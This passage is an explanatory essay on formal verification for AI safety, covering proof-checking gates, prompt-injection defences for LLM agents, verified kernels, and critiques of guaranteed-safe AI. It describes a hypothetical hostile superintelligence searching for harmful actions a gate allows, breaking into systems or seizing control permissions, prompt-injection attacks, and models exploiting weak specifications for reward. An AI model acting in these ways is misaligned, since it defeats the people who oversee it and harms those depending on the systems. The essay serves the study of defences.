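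For the same reason, a gate will reject some safe actions, and rejecting an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Keeping the sluices shut protects the towns' water in a dry month, but during a flood it might burst the dam. The gate therefore needs a simple backup controller that can put the river into a safe state without waiting for SuperMind. Ciliberto and colleagues include a backup controller that keeps running while the AI looks for a proof, so the proof must still hold after whatever the controller does in the meantime.

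### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the wider family of methods to which proof-carrying actions belong. Each method combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. For the pumps, the world model describes how pumping changes the river's flow, the specification states how much water the towns must receive, and the verifier checks whether an order could leave them with less.

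The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | none, or a learned simulator that nobody can read | cause-and-effect models, which experts may have checked in full | models proved to follow from physics, or rules that hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | none, people's general impressions, or ordinary language interpreted by an AI | hand-written rules for limited properties, or logic that uses learned concepts | comprehensive hand-written rules, or everything people might want in every context |
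| Verifier (0 to 10) | none, or tests | automated searches for failures | a limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

The budget rule needs hardly any world model, because it concerns the gate's own records. The rule about the river needs a much more detailed one. Engineers could write the flow equations by hand, or an AI could write a model for hydrologists to check. Even a perfect model of physics would not settle every question. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

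People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, but a model can allow for a range of behaviour without predicting what they will do. If the towns may draw anything from 20 to 80 units of water an hour, the verifier has to show that the order is safe throughout that range. This makes the proof more reliable and the gate stricter, since the gate will reject an order that is safe at 60 units but unsafe at 80.

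Dalrymple and colleagues argue that modelling an AI's surroundings may be easier than understanding the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays it well. But a real environment such as a river is harder to model than chess, and the main dispute about the approach is whether anyone can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough.

**The specification.** The purchasing rules are at level 3, hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state. A more ambitious specification would forbid harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the default is the towns' normal water supply, with a value of 0.8. If the diversion reduces this to 0.3 and ordinary cooling would have left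 it at 0.8, the diversion causes harm. If somebody instead sets the default at 0.2, the level during a severe drought, the same diversion no longer counts as harm. Whether an action counts as harm therefore depends on who chooses the default, and the paper presents the definition only as a starting point.

**The verifier.** The strongest result is a formal proof that the specified harm cannot happen in the world model, as in the budget example. The next strongest is a sound upper limit on the harm's probability. The weakest result that Dalrymple and colleagues accept is an estimate of such a limit that is certain to approach the right value as the computer keeps working. Until then, the estimate can be much too low. If a simulated river runs dry in 3 of a million random trials, the estimated risk is 3 in a million, but the risk in the model could easily be twice that. For a strong guarantee,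 the paper requires at least level 8, where people know how much the search has left uncovered when it stops.

These parts fit together in a single target. For an action a in a state s, let M(s, a) be the set of probability distributions that the world model allows for what happens next. The gate accepts the action only if the verifier shows that

P(specified harm) ≤ ε for every distribution P in M(s, a),

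where ε is the largest risk that people will accept from one action. Suppose that the model allows two rainfall forecasts, and running the pumps for an hour leaves the towns short with a probability of 2 in a million under one and 7 in a million under the other. The gate has to use the 7. It accepts the action if ε is 10 in a million and rejects it if ε is 5 in a million. A formal proof brings the probability down to zero, but only under the world model and only for the harm that somebody specified.

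### The error budget for a billion actions a day

A superintelligent economy would take so many actions that even a limit of one in a million per action could allow many harmful ones. If the gates handle a billion actions a day, 1,000 of them could be harmful. Over a century, the gates would handle about 3.65 × 10¹³ actions, so even a limit of one in a trillion could allow about 37 harmful ones.

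To limit the total risk, people can add the probabilities. For two actions A and B,

P(A or B does harm) = P(A does harm) + P(B does harm) − P(both do harm),

which is never more than the sum of the first two terms. If each action has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does is at most 1 per cent. It is 0.5 per cent if they always fail together. The same holds for any number of actions, so n actions with a limit of ε each have a total risk of at most nε, whether or not their failures are connected. To keep the total below 1 per cent for a century,

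ε ≤ 0.01/(3.65 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a closely related formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For such a small ε, the two calculations give almost the same result.

Nobody could establish a failure rate as low as 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ by testing. If n independent tests produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They would therefore need about 10¹⁶ tests without a failure, which would take about 30,000 years at a billion tests a day.

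Proofs help because most actions need not use any of the allowance. Under the world model, an order like the one for the pumps has no chance of exceeding the budget. If only 1,000 actions a day could affect the river, those actions could share the whole 1 per cent, each with an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That limit is still very strict, but a million times looser.

Errors in the model are harder to deal with. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the hydrologists have missed an underground channel that feeds the towns' wells. That chance alone uses up the century's whole risk allowance, however small a risk the verifier calculates for each action. A missed channel could also make thousands of approved actions harmful at once. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want people to monitor the world for signs that the model is wrong, and to disable the AI or hand over to a backup if they find any.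 They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

### What existing systems block and what they cost

Developers have begun to put gates like this around language-model agents. Most of these gates do not require the agent to supply a proof, because their rules are simple enough for a program to check without one.

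Much of the testing concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions, such as to send money to a new account, in an email or something else the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of such attacks, measures how often the attacker succeeds and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

One defence, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan, while the other reads untrusted text but cannot use any tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every action. It can therefore block a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email, even if the second model treated the email as genuine. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. *Can CaMeLs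 Talk?* (2026) describes the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

*Progent* (2025) sets rules for which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a newer system, APC, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, agents completed about 60 per cent of the banking tasks with Progent and 59 per cent with APC. They completed about 89 per cent of the office tasks with Progent and 87 per cent with APC.

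A rule that allows payments only to known accounts can noticeably reduce how many legitimate tasks an AI completes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested such a rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent, because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. No attack succeeded with or without the rule. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks for each condition, so it is weak evidence about rare failures. SuperMind's purchasing gate would also block legitimate purchases whenever the best supplier was new.

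*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original idea by verifying an agent's plan. The agent writes the plan as a kind of flow chart, and a verification program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. One airline rule, for instance, allows a cancellation only after the agent has confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown. If the proof fails, the agent gets the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. Because the agent may later depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each action just before it happens.

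He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. These were the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Test | Tasks completed with no gate | Completed with no gate and no broken rule | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, no gate and Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64% | 52% | 88% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| Retail orders | 54% | 46% | 90% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30% | 12% | 19% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

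With Soteria, no model broke any rule. In the airline and retail tests, agents also completed more tasks, because the verified plan specified their next step. He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but the third test only partly supports this. Opus completed 30 per cent of those tasks when it could break rules and 19 per cent when it could not.

The verified plans alone did not prevent violations. When He and colleagues ran the airline test with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and without the final monitor, the agent still broke rules 12 times. The perfect score also calls for some caution, because the monitor enforced the same rules that the test measured. He and colleagues corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score is good evidence that the gate enforced its rules, but weaker evidence that the rules covered everything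 the airline wanted. The tests also included no deliberate attacks.

Other systems try to catch harm that builds up over several actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that typical rules cover only the next action and perhaps one earlier warning. If a bank limits each transfer to 10,000, an agent can send 90,000 in ten transfers of 9,000. The paper's method checks the whole sequence of actions against rules about order and timing. *VIGIL* (2026) does something similar by turning each decision into one logical question about everything the agent has done so far. SuperMind's gate already adds up its spending, but it would need this kind of check to detect that ten harmless chemicals could be combined into a weapon, and someone would have to specify which combinations are dangerous.

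Somebody also has to turn written policies into formal rules, and language models can do much of this work. *NOMOS* (2026) produces gates that decide in microseconds without consulting a model, but one of the generated rules would have required the user's approval just to look up a flight's status. *VeriGuard* (2025) adds a proof that the gate's code meets its formal constraints, although a model also writes those constraints from a request in ordinary language. Users will soon report a mistake that makes a gate too strict, but one that makes it too loose may go unnoticed until an agent exploits it.

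Ciliberto and colleagues come closest to requiring a proof for every action. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the AI to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When the AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the gate blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. When an email instructs the AI to send the passport to another address, the gate blocks that too. The gate can stop both actions without detecting the commission or recognising the email as an attack.

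Requiring a proof also allows more flexible rules. A gate that only checks proofs can enforce any rule that people can state precisely, provided the AI can find the proofs, while a gate that has to work out whether an action is allowed is limited to rules that a program can always settle quickly. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, even for a malicious AI, as long as the gate works and its description of the tools is accurate. The travel example is an illustration, and they leave practical tests to later work. They want those tests to count completed tasks and rejected actions as well as violations, so that a gate that rejects everything cannot get a perfect score.

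Even the tests with attackers use attacks that people wrote in advance. *Bounded Agents* simulates a fully compromised model, but the harmful actions still come from AgentDojo's fixed list. A hostile SuperMind could study the rules and search for a harmful action that they allow, as it did with the pumps. Developers could test for this now by rewarding a strong model for every harmful purchase it gets through the gate in a simulated economy. People would judge the harm separately from the rules.

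## Verifying the software, the hardware and the AI model itself

The gate that checks SuperMind's proofs is a program running on a computer that SuperMind could try to break into. If the gate's code has a flaw, or another program can overwrite its memory, SuperMind can open the sluices without proving anything. People would therefore also want proofs about the gate's code and the computer it runs on, and ideally about SuperMind itself.

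A proof about the sluice controller's program would show that it never opens the gates too far, whatever commands and readings it receives. A proof about the machine it runs on would show that no other program can interfere with the controller and that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. A proof about SuperMind's neural network, the billions of learned numbers that produce its decisions, would show that SuperMind never asks for a harmful opening. AI has recently greatly reduced the work of proving things about programs, and proofs about whole operating systems are becoming practical, but nobody can yet prove anything so general about a large neural network.

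### The cost of verified software before AI

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with a proof that its code met its specification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort for seL4 at about 20 person-years. It also reports that CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

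Heiser writes that verification effort also grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification twice as long takes four times the work. Splitting the longer specification into two independent halves would reduce this to twice the work, though Heiser warns that the separate parts usually need longer specifications in total. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to have verified one at this level of effort.

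### Programs and proofs written by AI

In the November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) presented a benchmark for what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. One task described in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is to write a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s and to represent the sum of the two inputs. A verification tool checks the AI's answer and returns any error messages. For most tasks, the AI had five attempts.

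| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

Tegmark quoted the figures in the middle column, which no single model achieved. The figures differ between languages partly because Dafny and Verus fill in many routine steps automatically. However, a proof in Verus also has to rule out results that are too large to store, because Rust's whole numbers have a maximum size. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did worst in Lean because their Lean training had concentrated on mathematics instead of programs.

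Tegmark also reported that success at an easier task, proving an existing program correct, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 96 per cent came from several models combined. The best single model reached 89 per cent, still a large improvement on the 68 per cent, which also came from one model.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had specifications that a model had translated badly. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a useless program that always returns an empty list will pass.

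Training can teach a model to look for such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) rewarded models whenever a Dafny program passed verification. The success measure rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly because the models exploited weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models respond to the verifier's feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

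Later benchmarks used harder programs and more carefully checked specifications. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct Rust code for 97.5 per cent of them. It wrote an adequate specification for 57.2 per cent, and proved existing code correct for 13.8 per cent. It did all three from an ordinary description for only 6.8 per cent.

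Five months later, the company Asymptotic reported proofs for every problem in a slightly different version of the set. It translated the code and specifications into Lean, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

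The 14 and 100 per cent results, five months apart, are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while Asymptotic's agents could submit 40, test drafts in between and consult other finished proofs. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten, so the chance to correct mistakes mattered a great deal. The Verus proofs had been public since May, and Opus 5.5 may have seen some in training, but no Lean proofs existed for it to copy.

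Asymptotic was testing its own product, but Lean's checker confirmed every proof, so the results depend much less on trusting the company than most such claims do. Errors are more likely in the translated specifications. Test cases confirmed 658 of the 1,007, and the company relied on reviews for the rest, some of which covered only a sample.

Smaller models are catching up quickly. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest. If this continues, the proof may become one of the cheapest parts of a verified program. Someone would still have to write the specification, and Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their method works on customers' software for which no expert has written a specification in advance.

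### Machine-checked mathematics

OpenAI's mathematics results show how far automated proof has come outside programming. In August 2026, the company released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that Lean had checked every step of all ten. The 6 October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

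*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, people or other AIs would have to check about 216 results by reading them. Although the model can solve research problems, it made a sign error in a proof that a proof checker would have caught at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of the error the day after the release, and it revised fourteen others.

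Software is harder to verify because its requirements are harder to specify, a difficulty that these results do not test. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous open problem means and can often state it in a few lines, but nobody has written down everything people want from a banking system or a water authority's computers.

### Kernels and chips

AI has also helped to verify larger systems. According to the project behind the Lean proof language, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey took 27 working days with Claude's help to verify the part of the Move language that checks whether programs use data safely (Lean, 2026). Without Claude, the work would have taken an estimated five or six months. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

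In a more ambitious project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the whole 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students study and extend. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. Even if both authors worked every day, their combined time was less than one person's working year. They designed the overall plan, helped design its main intermediate steps, and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper. They are leading experts and had better tools than the seL4 team, so other teams may need longer.

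The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of code. That is ten times the ratio for seL4, but the length matters little because people do not have to read the proof. Verification is becoming cheap even though proofs are getting longer.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich start from the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed description of RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Their theorem covers eight processor cores running at once and holds even if the power fails at any moment. If somebody types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of the listed errors. The system can also run an arbitrary program without letting that program corrupt the kernel. This property is the most useful against a superintelligence, because it covers any program SuperMind could write.

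The xv6 theorem does not establish that one program cannot read another's secrets. The seL4 team has proved this kind of confidentiality, but only for computers using a single core. The xv6 theorem also does not establish that the system will respond at all, since a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. The evidence that xv6 does respond comes from running it.

The kernel runs on a chip, which also needs to be verified. Heiser writes that formal descriptions exist for the instructions of Arm and RISC-V processors, but there is no guarantee that a processor follows its description. AI may make chip verification cheaper too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its sole author, working evenings and weekends, directed AI agents to prove a theorem about a network and send its design for manufacture. This shows that one person can now attempt such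 a project, but a small custom design is far simpler than the processors in Alice's data centre.

### How ARIA changed direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its original director. The programme's first plan, published in early 2024, was to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check its proposals much as the gate checks SuperMind's.

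One part of the programme would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop AI that could use those tools. Other teams would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI companies would soon supply many of the abilities the money was meant to buy, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

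ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for uses in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress had disproved the idea that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Open availability is a serious problem for a gatekeeper, because someone who can download a model can run it without going through the gatekeeper. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

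ARIA therefore no longer needs to pay for an AI that can write proofs, but it has also stopped relying on governments to require those proofs. Its new plan is to protect the things an AI might attack, which a country can do even if others refuse to restrain their AIs.

Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent commands along dedicated wires, but many now send them over the internet. A firewall in front of a sluice controller could accept commands only from the water authority, and a proof could show that this holds for every message an attacker might send.

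An American military research programme called HACMS had already shown that this kind of defence was possible. Ammann writes that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. At a hackers' conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. These tests involved only human attackers, but they suggest that the proofs covered flaws that mattered in practice.

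ARIA now accepts proposals year-round from teams that will use AI to build verified security software. According to the later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system. ARIA had not yet announced the teams from its first cybersecurity round when it published that version, so there are no results to judge.

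### Why secure machines limit any superintelligence

Ordinary software has many flaws that a clever attacker can exploit. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At one bug per 1,000 lines, an operating system with 20 million lines would have 20,000 bugs. If one in 100 of them let an attacker in, there would be 200 ways in. If defenders repaired 95 per cent of those, SuperMind could still get in through any of the remaining ten.

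Greater intelligence helps SuperMind find those ten, but it doesn't help with a class of attack that a sound proof has ruled out, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Secure machines therefore lower the chance that a takeover succeeds, but they don't change the AI's goals. They also reduce attackers' advantage over defenders in widely used software.

People do not have to verify everything to get this benefit. Suppose the water authority runs its sluice controller and a public website on the same computer, under the seL4 kernel. The kernel gives each program permissions, called capabilities, and the website has permission only to read the water level. If SuperMind breaks into the website through a flaw in the site's unverified code, SuperMind can show the public a false level, but the kernel blocks it from operating the gates.

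The kernel can enforce only the permissions that people have set. If SuperMind operates the gates under a contract, it already has permission to move them and doesn't need to break in. It might also persuade a human operator to send the command. A verified kernel would still have enforced the mistaken setting that connected Claude to the internet in Anthropic's hacking tests.

The owner of a capability in seL4 can withdraw it at any time, along with any access that others have derived from it. People could use this as a dependable way to cut SuperMind off. But if SuperMind held the original capability, it could cut people off instead, and they could not break back in. Verified machines strengthen whoever holds the top-level permissions, so people need to secure those permissions before a superintelligence is running the system.

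### What people can prove about a neural network

The best-developed proofs about neural networks concern small changes to an input. Take a tiny network that sets the sluice opening, in metres, from two sensor readings a and b:

```
h1 = max(0, a + b)
h2 = max(0, a - b)
opening = h1 - h2
```

With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, the opening is 0.8. Each sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1, and engineers want to prove that the opening still cannot exceed 1.1.

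The simplest method tracks the range of possible values of each number through the network. The sum a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the difference a − b lies between 0 and 0.4. The opening must therefore lie between 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2, which is not enough to prove that it stays within the limit of 1.1.

This range is too wide because it combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, which cannot occur together. Since a is never below b here, the opening always equals

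(a + b) − (a − b) = 2b,

and it cannot exceed 1.0. A method that keeps track of how the numbers depend on each other can therefore prove the limit.

In general, such a proof shows that a network f responds to small changes in an input x by only a limited amount:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ within ε of x.

For a network that labels photographs, the equivalent proof might show that one particular photograph will keep the same label if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 1 per cent. The label could still be wrong, and the proof would not cover any other photograph.

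Larger networks are much harder to analyse. Each "max" in the example has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by proving that whole groups cannot occur or cannot cause harm. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of learned numbers, but the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. The calculated ranges also get less precise with each layer. If each layer makes the range twice as wide as it should be, the range is about 1,000 times too wide after ten layers and becomes too wide to be useful long before a hundred.

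Ammann hopes that neural certificates will extend proofs to larger systems. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves that a system has a desired property. It is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose engineers can show that whenever the river is within two metres of its target level, the network's next action reduces the difference by at least 20 per cent. After ten actions, at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the original difference remains. The shrinking difference serves as the certificate, so the engineers do not have to examine any sequence of ten actions.

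For complicated systems such as a power grid, AI could train another network to supply a certificate. The checker would still have to cover every state in the permitted range, and the result would depend on the model of the grid. Engineers can also leave the main network unverified and prove properties of the system it forms with a monitor and a backup controller, as Ammann describes.

### Why nobody can prove that a model "never deceives"

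A proof that SuperMind never deceives anyone needs a precise definition of deception, and the obvious ones do not work. Defining deception as saying something false would count honest mistakes as deception. It would also require a formal test of truth for anything SuperMind might say, from a pump's temperature to the causes of a war.

A better definition would forbid SuperMind from saying anything it believes is false. The verifier would then have to identify beliefs among the network's learned numbers, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of belief that they could write into a specification. SuperMind could also mislead people without saying anything false. For example, Bob could mislead Alice just by choosing which plans to show her. To cover this case, the definition would have to describe what Alice believes, what she wants to know and how Bob's choice affects her.

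Proofs about small changes to the input do not help much with language, because "the dam is safe" and "the dam is not safe" differ by one word and the model should respond to them very differently. A model that reads 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, also has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, so a proof would have to rely on some pattern in the network that covers them all.

People can prove narrower statements about the software around the model. For example, a small program could copy the water level from the gauge into Bob's daily report, and its developers could prove that the two numbers always match. Alice could then rely on that number even if Bob wanted to deceive her, but she would still have no guarantee that his explanation of it was accurate.

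### Turning learned knowledge into code

Tegmark proposes having the most powerful networks learn new methods and then write them down as ordinary programs, with proofs that the programs meet human specifications. People would run these programs instead of putting the networks in charge. Tegmark compares this to asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write down a new algorithm for flying a rocket, instead of putting him on board to steer.

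For instance, SuperMind might learn to predict the river from thousands of measurements and turn what it learned into a few pages of equations and rules. Engineers could test the predictions on new data and prove that the program never opens the gates beyond the limit, even when a prediction is wrong. SuperMind would not need access to the gates.

The difficulty is that a network may have learned things it cannot express as a compact program. People can recognise faces, for example, but cannot write down how they do it. Tegmark argues that cats cannot write code at all while people can write down a modest part of what they know, and he conjectures that this part grows with intelligence. If so, a superintelligence could extract most of its knowledge into programs.

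The talk presents no test of this conjecture. The vericoding results show that AI can write verified programs when given a specification, which supports the second half of the proposal, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI can extract what a network has learned. Tegmark's group is also working to verify the messaging app Signal, but that involves software people have already written. Even there, progress may be uneven, because Tan's early results on code from a cryptography library that Signal uses were weak, although they predate the strongest results on VeriContest.

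The conjecture could also be true and still not solve the problem. Suppose one network can extract half of its 100 useful skills into code, and a later one can extract 90 per cent of its 10,000. The later network extracts a far larger share, but the number of skills that remain only in the network rises from 50 to 1,000. Companies would still be tempted to run the network directly for those skills, especially if a rival did so.

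Researchers could test the idea now on tasks where they already have a good network. They could ask an AI to write a program that does the same job, measure how much less accurate it is than the network on new data, and see which safety properties they can prove about it. Repeating the test with stronger models would show whether the gap shrinks. They could reasonably start with river forecasting, because the physics is partly known and new measurements keep arriving. Conversation, which is much of what Bob does for Alice, would be much harder.

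## Where formal verification stops giving guarantees

The towns can still lose their water even if engineers have verified the gate, the chip it runs on and the controller on the sluices, and SuperMind attaches a valid proof to every action. The model of the river may be wrong, the specification may leave out the harm, or several actions that are harmless alone may do damage together.

In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs will not protect people from the AI dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues the same in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both critics, and Omohundro defends the approach in a long comment on that reply.

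### A proof about a model of the river

Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land or that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson concludes that any proof about an AI in the physical world will apply only to a simplified and uncertain model of that world. Hatfield-Dodds adds that using a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong.

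But a model can be vague without being wrong, just as the gate can allow for a range of demand from the towns without predicting it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation. The model allows everything the real river does, along with many things the river never does.

The method fails when the bounds are too wide. Suppose the river carries at least 100 units an hour, the towns need 50, and as far as hydrologists can tell, up to 60 units may leak into the ground before the towns' intake. Only 40 units are guaranteed to reach the intake, so the gate has to reject every pumping order, even if the towns have plenty of water. In a comment on the response, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. His claim seems too strong for rivers and power grids, where engineers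 have long worked with safety margins, but he may be right about harder cases.

The response also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, but the spring model had no certified error bound. A rough model that is good enough for most matches can still be unsafe against an opponent that searches for the shots it gets wrong.

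Proofs about the near future depend less on the model. Suppose a backup controller can refill the towns' reservoir from any level of 2 metres or more, and SuperMind's pumps lower it by at most 3 centimetres an hour. Before each hour of pumping, the gate then needs only a proof that the level is at least 2.03 metres, rather than a prediction for the whole summer. This method works only for harm that builds up slowly and that people can reverse, so it would not help with the release of a virus.

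*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. SuperMind, as a superintelligence, might be able to do that. If it found an effect that the hydrologists had left out, the proofs about the river would still be valid but would not protect the towns from that effect.

The towns also have to know that the sluice controller is the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that nobody can easily confirm that its wires and transistors match the description, or that it has no back door. The response suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but the towns would then have to trust whoever made the hardware.

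### Living things and people

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that much of the RNA in the human body is still unknown.

The response proposes a narrower test. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect anyone, so a checker could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, this would take 50,000 comparisons instead of a simulation of a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, and it would not cover sequences that code for a poison or a wheat disease. According to the response itself, the larger defence built on this test is too hard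 for current technology.

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never wanted a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesiser would make nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that the synthesiser makes only listed sequences, because the proof concerns only the machine and the list. The board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and it can make mistakes. If laboratories design 1,000 new sequences a day and the board can assess 20, nearly all the useful ones will have to wait for approval.

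Nobody could write such a list for conversation. According to the response, the approach doesn't seem promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people will do. The response suggests one limit that requires no theory of psychology. If an AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is, it can only give that answer or refuse. Its choice then carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes or no. If 1,024 pump schedules are equally acceptable, the choice among them can carry ten bits.

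Bob's morning report to Alice can carry many thousands of bits, and nobody knows how many are safe. One commenter on the response points out that the time an AI takes to answer can also carry a message. The limit on bits could work for pump schedules, but it would make Bob useless as an adviser.

### Harm that nobody wrote down

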